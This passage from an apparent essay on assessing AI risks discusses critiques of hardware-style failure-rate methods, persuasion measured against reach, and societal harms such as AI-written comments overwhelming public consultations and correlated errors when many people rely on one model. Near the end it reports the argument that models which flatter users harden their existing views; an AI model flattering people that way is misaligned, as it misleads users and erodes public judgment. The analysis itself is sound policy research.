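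Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, had already objected to borrowing such methods from hardware engineering. A valve or a circuit fails at random, at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of its design and so will fail every time the same conditions occur. Khlaaf also argued, as Narayanan and Kapoor did a year later, that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without defining the conditions in which it will operate.

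The objection about random failure is less damaging to SaferAI's models, which break down the attacker's actions rather than the AI's components. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that AI systems can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, which is one reason they changed the method. Khlaaf's point about operating conditions applies to both approaches. Murray and colleagues had to define each scenario narrowly enough to estimate, and they say that covering most of the world's cyber risk would take many more models. Adding up the nine scenarios therefore wouldn't give the total risk from releasing a model.

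### Persuasion and the limits of exposure

For persuasion, the number of people the AI reaches can matter more than how well it argues. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 900 people in which giving GPT-4 personal details about the person it was arguing with raised the odds of agreement by over 80%. If 20% of people would otherwise have agreed, an 80% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 31%.

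A chatbot can't persuade voters who never talk to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign's television advertisement reaches 500,000 people at a cost of $250,000 and persuades 1% of them. That is 5,000 voters at $50 each. A chatbot persuades 5% of the people who talk to it, but each conversation costs the campaign $2 to arrange, and the campaign can find only 20,000 people willing to have one. It persuades 1,000 voters at $40 each. The chatbot costs slightly less per voter persuaded but changes a fifth as many votes. A test of persuasiveness alone would have suggested that it changes more, because it is five times as persuasive.

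This limit depends on the product. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire shortly before a primary election. The recipients didn't have to seek out a chatbot, and the calls appeared to come from a local political figure. Similarly, people who use an assistant every day for work and shopping are already exposed to it before anyone tries to persuade them of anything. Assessors should therefore measure how many people a persuasive system would reach, and for how long, as well as how persuasive it is.

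### Harm that no single user causes

The formula for expected harm adds up the damage from separate acts, but some harms don't fit this formula. *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, the version of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' argument for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is about risks to a society's ability to work out what it wants and act on it through its institutions. The paper attributes these risks to widespread use rather than to any particular model output.

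Public consultations are the clearest example. Suppose an agency has staff to read 5,000 comments on a proposed rule, and 2,000 people normally write one each. With AI, each person can easily send ten different, well-argued comments. If they all do, the agency gets 20,000 and can read only a quarter of them. The ability to write a good comment quickly is harmless in each person's hands, and the damage begins only when the total exceeds what the staff can read. An assessor who studied any one user would therefore record a benefit and no damage, and multiplying that result by 2,000 would still give zero damage.

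Large numbers of requests can disrupt a public agency's work even without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that places such as Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. AI makes it easier to send requests or comments in such numbers, and people can do so without intending to disrupt anything. An agency could use AI to sort the comments it receives, but mistakes in the sorting would then determine whose views the staff read.

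Checking identities would stop one person from posing as thousands, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, point out that officials often treat a long, careful letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows the subject. Once anyone can produce such a letter in a minute, officials can no longer draw that conclusion, even if every sender is genuine. AI also lets people who struggle to write formal letters take part, so some of the extra comments are ones a consultation is meant to attract.

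Shared mistakes are another harm of this kind. If 101 people vote on a question and each independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they all take their answer from the same AI model, which is also right 55% of the time, the majority will be right only 55% of the time, even though no individual has become less accurate.

There is little evidence that AI is already doing this to public debate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people who use the same few models will come to think alike, and that models that flatter people will harden their existing views. They say the two effects could occur together and that it is hard to predict which will dominate, so almost any change in opinion could seem to confirm the theory. Overloaded offices are much easier to study, because an agency can count the comments it receives, measure the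 share its staff read, and test the process in advance by sending itself thousands of AI-written comments.
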